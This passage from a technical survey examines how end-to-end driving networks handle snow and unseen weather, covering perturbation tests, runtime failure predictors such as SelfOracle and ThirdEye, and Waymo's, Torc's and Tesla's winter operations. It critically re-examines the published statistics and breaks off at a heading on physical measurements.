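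The effect of the snow overlay also depended on the task. For a network that labels each pixel as road, car or some other class, the average overlap between its labels and the correct ones fell only from 0.66 without snow to 0.64 with it. A driving network can therefore leave the road under an overlay that still lets a labelling network recognise the road quite well.

The Udacity simulator can render falling snow and other weather itself, so the team could test whether training on overlays helps in a different kind of artificial weather. They let DAVE-2 drive on two new roads with the overlays switched on, while a control program with access to the road's position recorded the correct steering and throttle. They then trained the network for one more pass on these recordings. The published success rates are for a separate set of test roads.

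| Udacity weather | Success before | Success after | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 78% | 9 | 11 |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 5 | 11 |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 6 | 11 |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 2 | 8 |
| Dark, overcast | 5% | 85% | 7 | 12 |

The last two columns are not in the paper. The paper gives the number of test roads as 15, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14. In snow, for example, there were nine failures before and three after, which leaves 5 and 11 of 14 roads, or 35.7% and 78.6%. These match the published figures if the decimals are dropped, whereas 15 roads would give 40% and 80%. The 5% for dark weather is almost certainly a misprint for 50%, since the paper lists only seven failures there. Correcting it would reduce the largest reported improvement from 80 percentage points to about 36.

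The network therefore completed six more roads in snow. If the drives before and after were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. Two of the six may reflect better driving in general, because the network also completed two more roads in normal weather. The remaining improvement is encouraging, since the network ended up driving as well in snow as in normal weather.

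It is less clear that the overlays caused the improvement. The extra training also added new roads and correct steering for positions the network itself had reached, much as DAgger does. That alone could have made the network better at recovering from errors. A second network with the same extra training but no overlays would have shown whether the overlays helped, but the team did not report one. The overlays also seem to have included snow and fog, so the simulated snow and fog were not entirely new to the network.

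### Artificial snow in a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, moved the overlays into a full-sized car, a Volkswagen Passat fitted with a computer that alters the sensor data before it reaches the driving software. They tested 72 alterations in more than 740 test runs and report over 48 hours of real driving. The steering network resembled DAVE-2 and had learned from 150 drives along one 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane.

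The team first applied each alteration to a two-minute recording and compared the network's steering with its steering on the original images. This follows DeepRoad's rule but uses an average error instead of a count. They then checked whether the car's computer could apply the alteration within 33 milliseconds, the time between two camera images. If it could, they let the network steer the car along part of the street at 20 km/h. They began at severity 5 and lowered it after each failure.

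The study contains two kinds of artificial snow for the camera, "snow" and "snowflakes", with opposite results.

| Measure | Snow | Snowflakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.21 | 2.66 |
| Largest steering change | 2.42 rad (139°) | 6.45 rad (370°) |
| Average computing time | 13 ms | 6 ms |
| Result on the road | Passed at severity 5 | Passed only at severity 1 |

The snowflake effect caused the largest average error of all the camera alterations. At severities 2 to 5, the steering wheel swung so violently that the car could not properly begin its drive. With the other snow effect, the car completed the route even at the highest severity. A team that tested only one effect could have concluded either that the network was robust to snow or that it could not drive in it. The successful result also seems to rest on a single drive of a few hundred metres, which takes about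 a minute.

Open-loop error correlated only moderately with failure on the road (rank correlation 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a filter that removes the smooth parts of an image, the mean squared error was just 0.10, but the car hit an obstacle near the end of the route. With artificial raindrops, the error was 0.80, but the car completed the route at severity 5. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that none of the five alterations with the largest open-loop errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. That comparison means little if each alteration had only one drive at each severity, because every failure rate is then either 0% or 100% and many tie for the highest.

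The team also tested a modular system that finds obstacles by lidar. It isn't a behavioural-cloning model, but its results show why realistic snow is hard to use in a moving car. Two models that calculate how flakes scatter laser light took 22 and 36 seconds for each scan, when the limit was 0.2 seconds. The researchers therefore wrote faster approximations, in which a point at distance d survives with probability

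P(d) = e^(−αd)

A larger α means worse weather. If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres and 37% of those at 50 metres remain. With the fast version of snow, the car completed its route at the lowest of three severities and failed at the other two.

### Training on alterations and testing in real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues then made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the type of alteration and its severity at random, and trained the steering network on both the originals and the copies. They compared this network with the original one on the full 450 metres, this time with real disturbances. Each network drove three times in each condition.

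| Condition | Original network | Trained on alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one of twelve drives, and the retrained network completed all twelve. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The retrained network also stayed slightly closer to the reference path in ordinary conditions, so the added robustness did not reduce its accuracy there.

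The alterations included artificial raindrops, sun glare and dark splatter, which resemble three of the real disturbances. They seem to have included nothing like a wet road surface, so the wet-road result is better evidence that training on alterations helps with changes the researchers did not imitate. But the original network also succeeded in one of its three drives on the wet road, so that result alone is weak evidence.

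The researchers ran all of these tests on the street where they had trained the network. They point out that they trained in autumn and tested in winter, and that the parked cars had changed in between. The houses and curves were still the same, however, so the network may have learned only to recognise this particular street when the view is obscured, which would help little on other streets.

Although the testing took place in winter, the study included no real snow, so its results can't show whether training on artificial snow helps on a snowy road. If the two snow effects only add falling flakes, as the nuScenes-C recipe does, neither is likely to have prepared the network for a street whose surface and edges had turned white.

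### Measuring the realism of added snow

Researchers have mostly judged the realism of added snow by eye. Zhang and colleagues compared their generated pictures with frames from the YouTube video and found them similar. In the 2025 benchmark, the researchers excluded DeepRoad-style image translation because it works only on pictures like its training images. They also excluded style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another, because it exaggerated textures and colours. Neither judgement shows whether a driving model reacts to the pictures as it would to real snow.

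A more useful test is whether artificial and real weather cause the same failures. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports that detectors which do better on artificially corrupted images also tend to do better in real rain, snow and fog. This supports using simple artificial weather to compare detectors. The result may not carry over to steering, because an object detector does not have to find the edge of a snow-covered road.

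The real-car study allows a rough comparison of artificial and real weather for steering, though only with rain. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but with real drops on the windscreen it failed on all three drives, after 35% to 61% of the street. The comparison is imperfect because the drives with real drops used a longer route and took place on different days. Still, a team that had relied on the artificial drops would have missed a serious weakness. The successful drive with artificial snow may also fail to predict performance in real snow.

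Newer generators, such as diffusion models, may produce more convincing snow. These build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and they can follow a written description of the weather. Andrea Stocco, who worked on both perturbation studies, also co-wrote a 2025 paper on using diffusion models to create test images for driving systems. Speed is a difficulty in closed-loop tests, because a generator would have to alter each image within about 33 milliseconds to keep up with the camera in the real-car study. Recorded images have no such time limit, but researchers would still have to check that the generator doesn't move the road. The most direct check of realism would be to record one street before and after a snowfall, add artificial snow to the earlier recording, and see whether a driving model makes the same errors on both snowy versions.

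## Predicting failure as simulated weather worsens

If a car had a few seconds' warning that its driving model was about to fail in snow, it could slow down or hand control to a person. A failure predictor gives this warning by monitoring the model or its input during driving. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built one called SelfOracle and tested it in the Udacity simulator by making the weather gradually worse.

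They recorded themselves driving ten laps on each of three tracks, at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), in the simulator's default sunny weather. They then trained three behavioural-cloning networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, on the recordings. Each trained network could drive several laps of every track in that weather without crashing or leaving the road.

The researchers then added a day/night cycle, rain, snow and fog to the simulator. The rain, snow and fog are made of moving particles, and their intensity rises and falls in a 60-second loop. Snow ranges from 100 to 800 particles per second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and rain from 100 to 10,000. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 drives. The conditions were sunshine, each of the four changes alone, and the day/night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog.

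The particles change what the camera sees, but the paper does not describe reduced grip or snow settling on the road. The third track appears in the reference list as "Snow Mountain Track", so the sunny training data may have included snowy scenery.

### How SelfOracle sets its alarm

SelfOracle uses only the camera images and ignores what happens inside the driving network. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from that list. Stocco and Calzana trained it on sunny images alone, so it should rebuild those well and snowy ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the two pictures:

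e = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

Here x is a value in the original picture, x′ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt one, and W, H and C are the picture's width, height and number of colour channels.

The next step is to fit a gamma distribution to the errors on sunny images. This is a skewed curve for positive quantities, with a shape α, a rate β and a mean of α/β. The researchers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that, under the fitted curve,

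P(e > θ) = ε

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sunny errors average 0.04 and the fitted shape is 1. The rate is then 1/0.04 = 25, and the formula simplifies to P(e > θ) = exp(−25θ). For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is ln(20)/25 ≈ 0.12, so a snowy picture with an error of 0.15 raises an alarm. If the engineers accept a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the threshold rises to ln(100)/25 ≈ 0.18, and the same picture no longer raises an alarm.

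In one of the paper's real fits, the shape was 15 and the rate 392, which gives a mean error of about 0.038 and thresholds of about 0.056 for 5% and 0.065 for 1%. This curve is much narrower than the invented one, so a fairly small rise in the error triggers an alarm. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

The method needs no examples of snow or of failures. This is its main advantage, because engineers who had such examples could add them to the driving model's training data.

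### Failures predicted and false alarms

Stocco and Calzana divided the recorded drives into windows of 30 frames (about three seconds). An alarm counted as correct only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames before a crash or road departure, leaving more than four seconds to react. The table gives the results for the type of autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting.

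| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | Alarm rate in sunshine | Alarm rate in harmless windows with changed weather | Correct alarms in changed weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction says 77% of failures were predicted with a false-alarm rate of 1% in ordinary conditions, but its results table gives a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. With three-second windows, a rate of 4.6% means about one false alarm a minute in sunshine, which few drivers would tolerate. The stricter setting gives one roughly every 25 minutes but misses 44% of failures. The researchers' own version of DeepRoad's image check predicted only 33% of failures at the 5% setting, with a similar rate of false alarms.

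Predictions became only slightly worse when the researchers required an alarm about six seconds before the failure. They warn that the test design may explain this, because the weather changed smoothly and most images contained a good deal of it. An alarm six seconds ahead may therefore have been triggered by the falling snow, which would have been there whether or not the car was about to leave the road.

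### Unfamiliar images and imminent failure

SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar an image is, and an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a failure. In changed weather at the 5% setting, 1,027 of its 1,432 alarms counted as false. Some of these may have been real warnings that came too early to count, but in many cases the car must have driven through the weather without failing.

The driving networks Chauffeur and DAVE-2 drove the same tracks in the same kinds of weather, but Chauffeur had 121 failures in the analysis and DAVE-2 had 196. Only 20% of SelfOracle's alarms were correct when Chauffeur was driving, compared with 33% for DAVE-2. SelfOracle does not adjust for which network is driving, so it warns about snow that the better network can handle.

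The summer-trained BLIP-2 network in VISTA is a more extreme case, because it hardly ever failed on snow, yet an autoencoder trained on the same recordings would probably flag most snowy frames. An autoencoder could also miss a change that does affect driving. The one-pixel shift that disrupted the Tartu car's driving in certain turns would hardly have raised an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

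The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the car fails. Let p be the share of windows that precede a failure, r the share of those windows with an alarm, and f the share of harmless windows with an alarm. Then

share of correct alarms = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In SelfOracle's test, about 5.7% of windows preceded a failure. The predictor detected 77% of these and raised false alarms on 11.9% of the others, which implies that 28% of its alarms were correct. If only one window in a thousand preceded a failure and the other two rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.6%. A better driving model can therefore make the same failure predictor much less useful, because there are fewer failures to predict.

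### Rain, fog and snow at ten intensities

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of failure inside the driving network. Their tool, which has the same name, calculates an attention map showing how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering. To reduce noise in the map, it repeats the calculation on 20 slightly altered copies of the image and averages the results. In one example, DAVE-2's attention was on the lane edges during ordinary driving and spread into the background a few seconds before the car left the road.

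One of the two best versions of ThirdEye scores how much the attention map changes from one frame to the next, an idea similar to using jerky steering as a warning sign. But the published formula averages the signed pixel differences, so increases and decreases can cancel. If attention moved from the lane to a tree without changing in total, the score would be zero.

For this study, DAVE-2 drove ten laps each in rain, fog and snow, one at each intensity from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%. The sky stayed bright, so only the particles changed. The researchers also used 21 laps from the SelfOracle work in harsher conditions, including dark skies and the day/night cycle. They counted an alarm as correct if it came in a one-second window one, two or three seconds before a failure.

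On the 30 milder laps, ThirdEye predicted 96% of failures, and 34% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle predicted 98%, and 23% of its alarms were correct. Looking inside the network reduced false alarms on these laps but did not catch more failures. In the harsher weather, ThirdEye predicted all failures and SelfOracle predicted 87%.

Stocco and colleagues report a much larger advantage in harsh weather, based on the F₃ score:

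F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The F₃ score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures predicted, and gives more weight to recall. The reported F₃ scores are 80% for ThirdEye and 33% for SelfOracle, an improvement of 142%. But SelfOracle's published averages of 23% precision and 87% recall give an F₃ of about 68%. Unless the individual results behind those averages were very uneven, the improvement was closer to 18%.

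The published figures combine rain, fog and snow at all ten intensities, so they do not show how much snow it took before DAVE-2 began to leave the road, or whether its failures were harder to predict in snow than in fog. Even separate figures for snow would give only a rough answer, because with one lap per intensity the car might fail at 40% and complete the lap at 50% by chance. The percentages are simulator settings, so 50% snow does not correspond to a known snowfall or visibility on a real road.

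### Checking steering against a mirror image

MarMot, a tool that Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) describe in *MARMOT*, turns the metamorphic test into a failure predictor. While the car drives, the program alters each camera image and compares the network's two steering commands. Its most successful rule for weather uses a mirror image, for which the steering should be equal and opposite. If s(x) is the steering for the original and s(x̃) the steering for its mirror image, the score is

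u = |s(x) + s(x̃)|

If the network steers 5° to the right on the original image and 4° to the left on the mirror image, the score is |5 − 4| = 1. If it steers 5° to the right on both, the score is 10, and at least one of the commands must be wrong. The other rules darken the image, reduce its colour, blur it or add noise, none of which should change the steering. MarMot raises an alarm when the score is more than 10% above the highest one seen in ordinary driving.

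Ayerdi and colleagues tested these rules on the 30 laps with rain, fog and snow, plus one with a day/night cycle. These laps contain 65 road departures that followed a long enough stretch on the road. The mirror rule predicted 54% of them, the darkening and noise rules 34% each, and the blurring rule none. SelfOracle predicted all 65, although it also raised alarms on 17% of the sunny stretches, compared with 20% for the mirror rule.

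The false-alarm rates are very uncertain. A single false alarm counts as 10%, so there seem to have been only ten sunny stretches. The stretches also came from the recordings used to train the driving network and the autoencoders, so a new drive in sunshine could well cause more false alarms.

The researchers also tested MarMot on harmless weather-like changes, using a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. They altered its camera images in 13 ways, including fog but not snow. On one circuit, the mirror rule raised an alarm in 35% of the recordings that ended with the robot leaving the track and in 50% of the laps with milder, harmless alterations. The harmless laps gave the rule more opportunities to raise an alarm because they lasted longer than the seven seconds that typically passed between a severe alteration and a failure. The figures on the other circuit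 were 65% and 8%, so a threshold that works on one road may be almost useless on another.

### Failures on a clear day

ThirdEye has a clearer advantage over SelfOracle when the weather is normal and the driving network is at fault. Stocco and colleagues tested damaged copies of DAVE-2 in sunshine, including some trained with wrong steering labels. SelfOracle warned of 97% of the resulting failures one second ahead, but only 54% three seconds ahead. ThirdEye warned of all of them at both times.

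In one of these drives, the network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. SelfOracle's reconstruction error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the track, because until then the camera had shown an ordinary sunny road. ThirdEye's score had risen several seconds earlier.

MarMot's results also depend on the cause of failure. The rule that reduces colour predicted 88% of the failures by damaged networks but only 17% of those in changed weather. The mirror rule predicted 43% and 54%, respectively. Engineers would therefore probably need more than one kind of failure predictor.

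### Disagreement between networks as a measure of uncertainty

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, estimated uncertainty by comparing several steering predictions for the same image. A deep ensemble makes these predictions with networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should agree on images like those in the training data and may disagree on others. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of their outputs.

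In an invented example, five networks might steer 1°, 2°, 2°, 2° and 3° on a sunny image, a standard deviation of about 0.6°. On a snowy image they might steer −6°, −3°, 1°, 4° and 9°, a standard deviation of about 5.3°. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. If all five followed the same streak of snow towards the verge, their uncertainty score would be low.

Monte Carlo dropout is a way to obtain several predictions with less computation. It trains one network and runs it repeatedly on the same image, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off.

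On the 30 milder laps, an ensemble of ten networks predicted 100% of failures one second ahead, 98% two seconds ahead and 79% three seconds ahead. On average, 96% of its alarms were correct. A smaller ensemble of five networks needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor.

These results are probably too favourable. Grewal and colleagues chose the best configurations and the best threshold for each method after seeing how well they predicted the test failures, whereas engineers would have to choose in advance. Each set of weather drives also had only one sunny lap for counting false alarms. In the harsher weather, the ten-network ensemble predicted every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct.

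Results for the same methods differ across the three studies that used the milder laps. In each cell, the first figure is the share of failures predicted and the second is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Failure predictor | Stocco and colleagues | Grewal and colleagues | Ayerdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 98% / 23% | 84% / 44% | 100% / 98% |
| ThirdEye | 96% / 34% | 75% / 12% | – |
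| Ensemble of ten networks | – | 92% / 96% | 26% / 100% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 83% / 26% | 17% / 85% |
| MarMot's mirror rule | – | – | 54% / 95% |

The high shares of correct alarms in the last column mean little, because with 65 failures and apparently ten sunny stretches, a device that always raised an alarm would be correct 87% of the time. The difference between 92% and 26% for the ensembles is harder to explain. Ayerdi and colleagues set a stricter kind of threshold, but that cannot fully explain it, because their ensemble also did poorly on a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Stretches before a failure had a higher uncertainty score than sunny ones in only 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The two teams also trained their networks separately and combined the scores over different lengths of time, and either could have contributed to the difference.

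The uncertainty-weighted measure that Aich and colleagues tested in CARLA in 2025 also suggests that uncertainty contains useful information about driving. But computing that measure requires the correct action for each image, which a failure predictor has to work without.

### Whether a warning would come in time

In every simulated weather drive, the car kept driving until it failed, and the researchers compared the alarms with the failures afterwards. They did not test whether slowing down after an alarm would have kept the car on the road.

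Stocco and colleagues consider three seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph in the Udacity simulator. At that speed, a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. The distance it needs to stop from speed v with deceleration a is

d = v² / 2a

On a dry road with a deceleration of 7 m/s², the braking distance is about 13 metres. If snow allows only 2 m/s², it is about 45 metres, even with no delay before braking. A car might avoid leaving the road by slowing down without stopping, but a warning time that is ample on the simulator's roads could be too short on real snow.

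## Commercial driving systems in winter

A failure predictor reacts while the car is driving, but a taxi company can also keep its cars parked when a storm is forecast. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi subsidiary, plans to park its cars in heavy snow. By November 2026 it was carrying passengers in Denver, where snow is common, and both Tesla and the truck developer Torc Robotics had tested in Michigan. None of these systems provides a clean test of unseen weather, because Waymo and Torc train on snowy driving and Tesla probably does too.

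### How Waymo prepares for snow

Waymo has run cold-weather tests since 2012 (Waymo, 2017), when it was a Google project driving modified Lexus cars around Lake Tahoe. In March 2017 it was back there with minivans, collecting snow data to train its software (Fortune, 2017).

*Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) describes the company's current approach. Waymo collects driving data in many kinds of snow, builds one system for all its cities, tests it, and then opens a service with rules about when the cars may operate. By October 2025 it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and its software had learned from this driving. Waymo tests the system on public roads, in simulation and on closed courses, where the car can lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. Simulation also lets engineers work on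 snow in summer and prepare for rare events, such as the heavy snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.

Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Its newest taxi, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Waymo wrote in a November 2026 post that its cars also measure traction under each wheel, will run on snow tyres, and have heaters and tiny wipers to keep the sensors clear. Alaska News quoted the post in *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026). Waymo therefore deals with grip and speed, which the Tartu and VISTA tests left out, but if its cars drive well on snow, that will be partly because of the tyres and heaters.

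Waymo describes a separate judgement about the road surface, an intermediate output of a kind that PilotNet lacks, so its system is probably not a single end-to-end network from images to steering. The company also does not explain whether the cars learned to choose a path by copying human drivers. Its results on snow, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about behavioural cloning.

### The winter of 2025–26

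On 3 March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars on wintry streets in six cities, which Westword lists as Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The Philadelphia clip shows a car on a lightly dusted Market Street that a plough had just cleared, according to Hunt (2026), while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit faced harder conditions. The Philadelphia cars had been driving themselves since December with a person on board. The clips show Waymo's cars handling those stretches of road, but because Waymo chose them, we can't tell how many other stretches ended with a takeover.

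Denver had an unusually warm and dry winter, which limited what Waymo could learn there before opening its service. Its test cars still had people in the driver's seat. In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026), the company says the mild winter mattered little because the whole fleet benefits from what any one car learns, including in a Minneapolis snowstorm. This is a sensible way to prepare a taxi service, but it means the system has already encountered snow elsewhere by the time a Denver car first drives in it.

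In April, a photographer spotted a Waymo car in the snowy centre of Truckee, a Californian mountain town. Waymo confirmed to KUNR that it was testing its newest system there with a safety driver (*Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, 2026). David Feil-Seifer, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, explained that California let Waymo test without a driver only in certain areas near the state's large cities. The driver's presence in Truckee is therefore weak evidence of how often the car needed help.

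### Denver, Detroit, Alaska and Toronto

In February 2026 Steven Waslander, who studies winter driving at the University of Toronto, said that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain, although he considered many such conditions manageable. Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September. By November it had 60 cars there, covering 50 square miles (130 square kilometres), according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. But the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) that the company was still testing its cars in snow. Waymo says it uses trained human drivers to check the system in snowy cities.

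Detroit is at an earlier stage. Waymo had tested there in earlier winters when it announced its plans for the city in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025). It began driving downtown without anyone at the wheel in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026). Waymo also plans to operate in Toronto. Experts told Hughes that snow is a solvable problem but will take more training data and time (*Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, 2026).

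Waymo is collecting some of that data in Alaska during the winter of 2026–27, and is also testing on closed courses. Its cars have appeared in Fairbanks. RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which a spokesman told the local radio station KUAC that each car would have a specialist at the wheel. Fairbanks gets less snow than Buffalo, where Waymo tested in 2023–24, but the snow stays on the ground for about half the year. In December the city has less than four hours of daylight. At around 30 below zero, car exhaust freezes into ice fog, and researchers have found that exhaust condensing in cold air can make a lidar detect objects that aren't there.

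### Torc's trucks and Tesla's cameras

Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, has extended its public-road testing from Virginia and Texas to the area around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Dave Anderson, its vice president of engineering, said in FreightWaves' *Torc Robotics takes autonomous trucks into Michigan's snow and ice* that the company wanted snow and ice, which are scarce around Dallas. The trucks carry cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Torc hopes to begin commercial operation in 2027.

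Torc calls its current software, AV 3.0, end-to-end, but unlike PilotNet it has separate components for perception, prediction and planning. Engineers can train these together as one neural network but can also check and update them separately. Anderson described the previous version as a "monolithic black box", which is the usual complaint about end-to-end networks. He also said that harsher environments feed into the trucks' learned behaviour. Snow from Michigan is therefore becoming training data, although he did not explain whether the trucks learn by imitating human drivers. The trucks may have driven in snow before Michigan, since Torc is based in Blacksburg, Virginia, a mountain town that gets some snow in most winters.

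Of the commercial systems, Tesla's is probably the closest to behavioural cloning. Since 2024 the company has described its driver-assistance software as a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. This description suggests a good deal of imitation but doesn't specify how much of the behaviour comes from copying people. Tesla sells cars in Canada and Norway, so the clips very likely include snow.

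Unlike Waymo and Torc, Tesla relies on cameras. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Tesla limits its taxi service at night because pets are hard to see. Snow may cause similar problems for cameras. Lidar and radar would give the car other measurements to fall back on, although snow affects lidar too.

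Tesla's two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, was on Detroit-area roads by early November 2026 (WJR, 2026, *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race*). Henry Payne, a car columnist at The Detroit News, expects the region's changing weather to help show how Tesla's cameras compare with Waymo's mix of sensors (WJR, 2026, *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?*). That comparison would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their software, training data and rules for when to drive.

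### Why training on snow changes the question

Once a company trains its system on snow, driving in snow no longer tests generalisation to unseen weather. In the notation used for CARLA, the Tartu experiment measured something like S(summer, snow), the success on snow of a network trained without it. Waymo's tests measure S(summer and snow, snow), which could be excellent even if the same system would have failed completely without snowy recordings in its training data.

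A company could measure how much snowy recordings contribute to its system's driving in snow by training a copy without them and comparing both versions on the same snowy roads. It could start in simulation to avoid risking a car. Public footage shows only the fully trained version, so it can't be used to measure that contribution.

Some winter conditions may still be new to a system trained on snow. Ice fog in Fairbanks could be one, although Waymo has tested in many cold places and may have encountered it before. The first drives there would be informative if the company recorded how its existing software performed before adding any Alaskan data. Waymo is making the trip to collect such data, so the opportunity will be brief.

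### Service suspensions

Waymo intends to limit or pause its service when the weather goes beyond the conditions it has tested, which it calls its operational design domain. It warns that pauses may last hours or even days. A spokesman, Ethan Teicher, earlier told Smart Cities Dive that the company would treat snowfall as a cautious driver would and stop if conditions exceeded what its technology could handle.

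The best record so far of how such pauses work comes from rain. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. It also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that spring after some drove into standing water. It suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, a day when at least two of its cars blocked traffic on flooded roads in San Francisco. Five days later it suspended the service again at 4 a.m., ahead of another storm.

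Only the later Bay Area pause clearly came before the trouble. The floods also show that a general claim about weather can leave out a lot. In October 2025 Waymo listed rain among the conditions its cars handled successfully, which was presumably true of most rain. A claim that its cars can drive in snow could likewise be true of a light dusting on a Philadelphia street but not of a blizzard.

Pauses also distort any average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 20 snowy days, 16 with light snow and 4 with heavy snow, and that the cars would drive the same distance on each. If they need one takeover per 1,000 km in light snow and ten in heavy snow, the average over all 20 days is

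(16 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 20 = 2.8 takeovers per 1,000 km

If the company suspends service on the four worst days, the recorded figure falls to 1. Suspending service makes passengers safer, but the lower figure does not show how the cars would have driven in heavy snow. A fair comparison with human drivers would have to leave the same four days out of their figures too.

In November 2026 Waymo suspended freeway driving in every state, after California barred its cars from freeways because of incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles. Unless Waymo lifts the suspension, the results from its cars' first winter in Denver will cover only slower streets, where slipping is usually less dangerous.

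### What the crash figures cover

Waymo's published comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers uses figures from warm places. Waymo lists the following driverless miles through June 2026:

| Area | Million miles |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 |
| Total | 271.3 |

Waymo reports that over this distance its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. Alaska News notes that the data include no snow. Kothari (2025) pointed out in *Waymo Robotaxis Are Better Than Human Drivers. But Not Everywhere* that the data in an earlier version of the comparison also included no snow.

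Denver's crash figures do not yet show how safely Waymo's cars drive in winter weather. Police there have responded to four crashes involving the cars. None caused injuries, and Waymo was not at fault in any of them. The figures cover only a dry winter of testing with people at the wheel and less than three months of public service. The city also cannot require Waymo to share its data.

Even a full winter without a serious crash would be fairly weak evidence that Waymo drives safely on snow. Waymo's 82% reduction corresponds to 357 fewer airbag crashes, so the human drivers in the comparison would have had about 435, or one every 620,000 miles. At that rate they would average only 0.08 such crashes in 50,000 miles, so Waymo could drive that far on snow without one and still be much worse than a person.

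The Poisson model gives a rough idea of how much driving would be enough. If D is the average distance between human crashes, a system that is no better than a person has a probability of e^(−d/D) of covering distance d without one. For this to fall to 5%,

d = D × ln 20 ≈ 620,000 × 3.0 ≈ 1.9 million miles

If each of Denver's 60 cars drove 150 miles a day, they would need about 200 snowy days to cover that distance. The required distance would be shorter if people crash more often on snow, but a fair comparison would need the human crash rate on the same roads in the same weather.

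Takeovers by safety drivers would provide evidence much faster than crashes, because they are usually far more common, and Waymo already has safety drivers on snowy roads. If Waymo published the number of takeovers and the distance driven in each kind of snow, outsiders could see which kinds still cause its cars trouble. Outsiders would also need to know what the company tells its drivers about when to take over.

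## Deciding what counts as nominal and what as extreme

A company has to sort snow into kinds before it can publish its takeovers for each kind. Researchers face a similar decision when they treat summer driving as nominal and snow as extreme. They can separate nominal from extreme conditions by the name of the condition, a physical measurement, a simulator's intensity setting, distance from the training data, or whether the model fails. The same drive can be classified differently depending on which definition they use.

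### Names

Under the simplest definition, a condition is nominal if its name describes the training data. The Tartu team used this definition to compare autumn with snow, and Mallak and Maalouf's factor tags are a more detailed version of it.

Weather and season names are easy to use and understand, but each covers a wide range of conditions. "Snow" can mean a light dusting, a packed white road or a blizzard. Season names are vague too. Tampuu and colleagues recorded their training drives from May to October 2021, yet they described their recordings from May 2022 as early spring and kept them out of training. Their autumn road tests took place in late November, about a month after the training recordings ended, when most Estonian trees are bare, so the nominal baseline was already somewhat outside the training data.

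### Physical measurements

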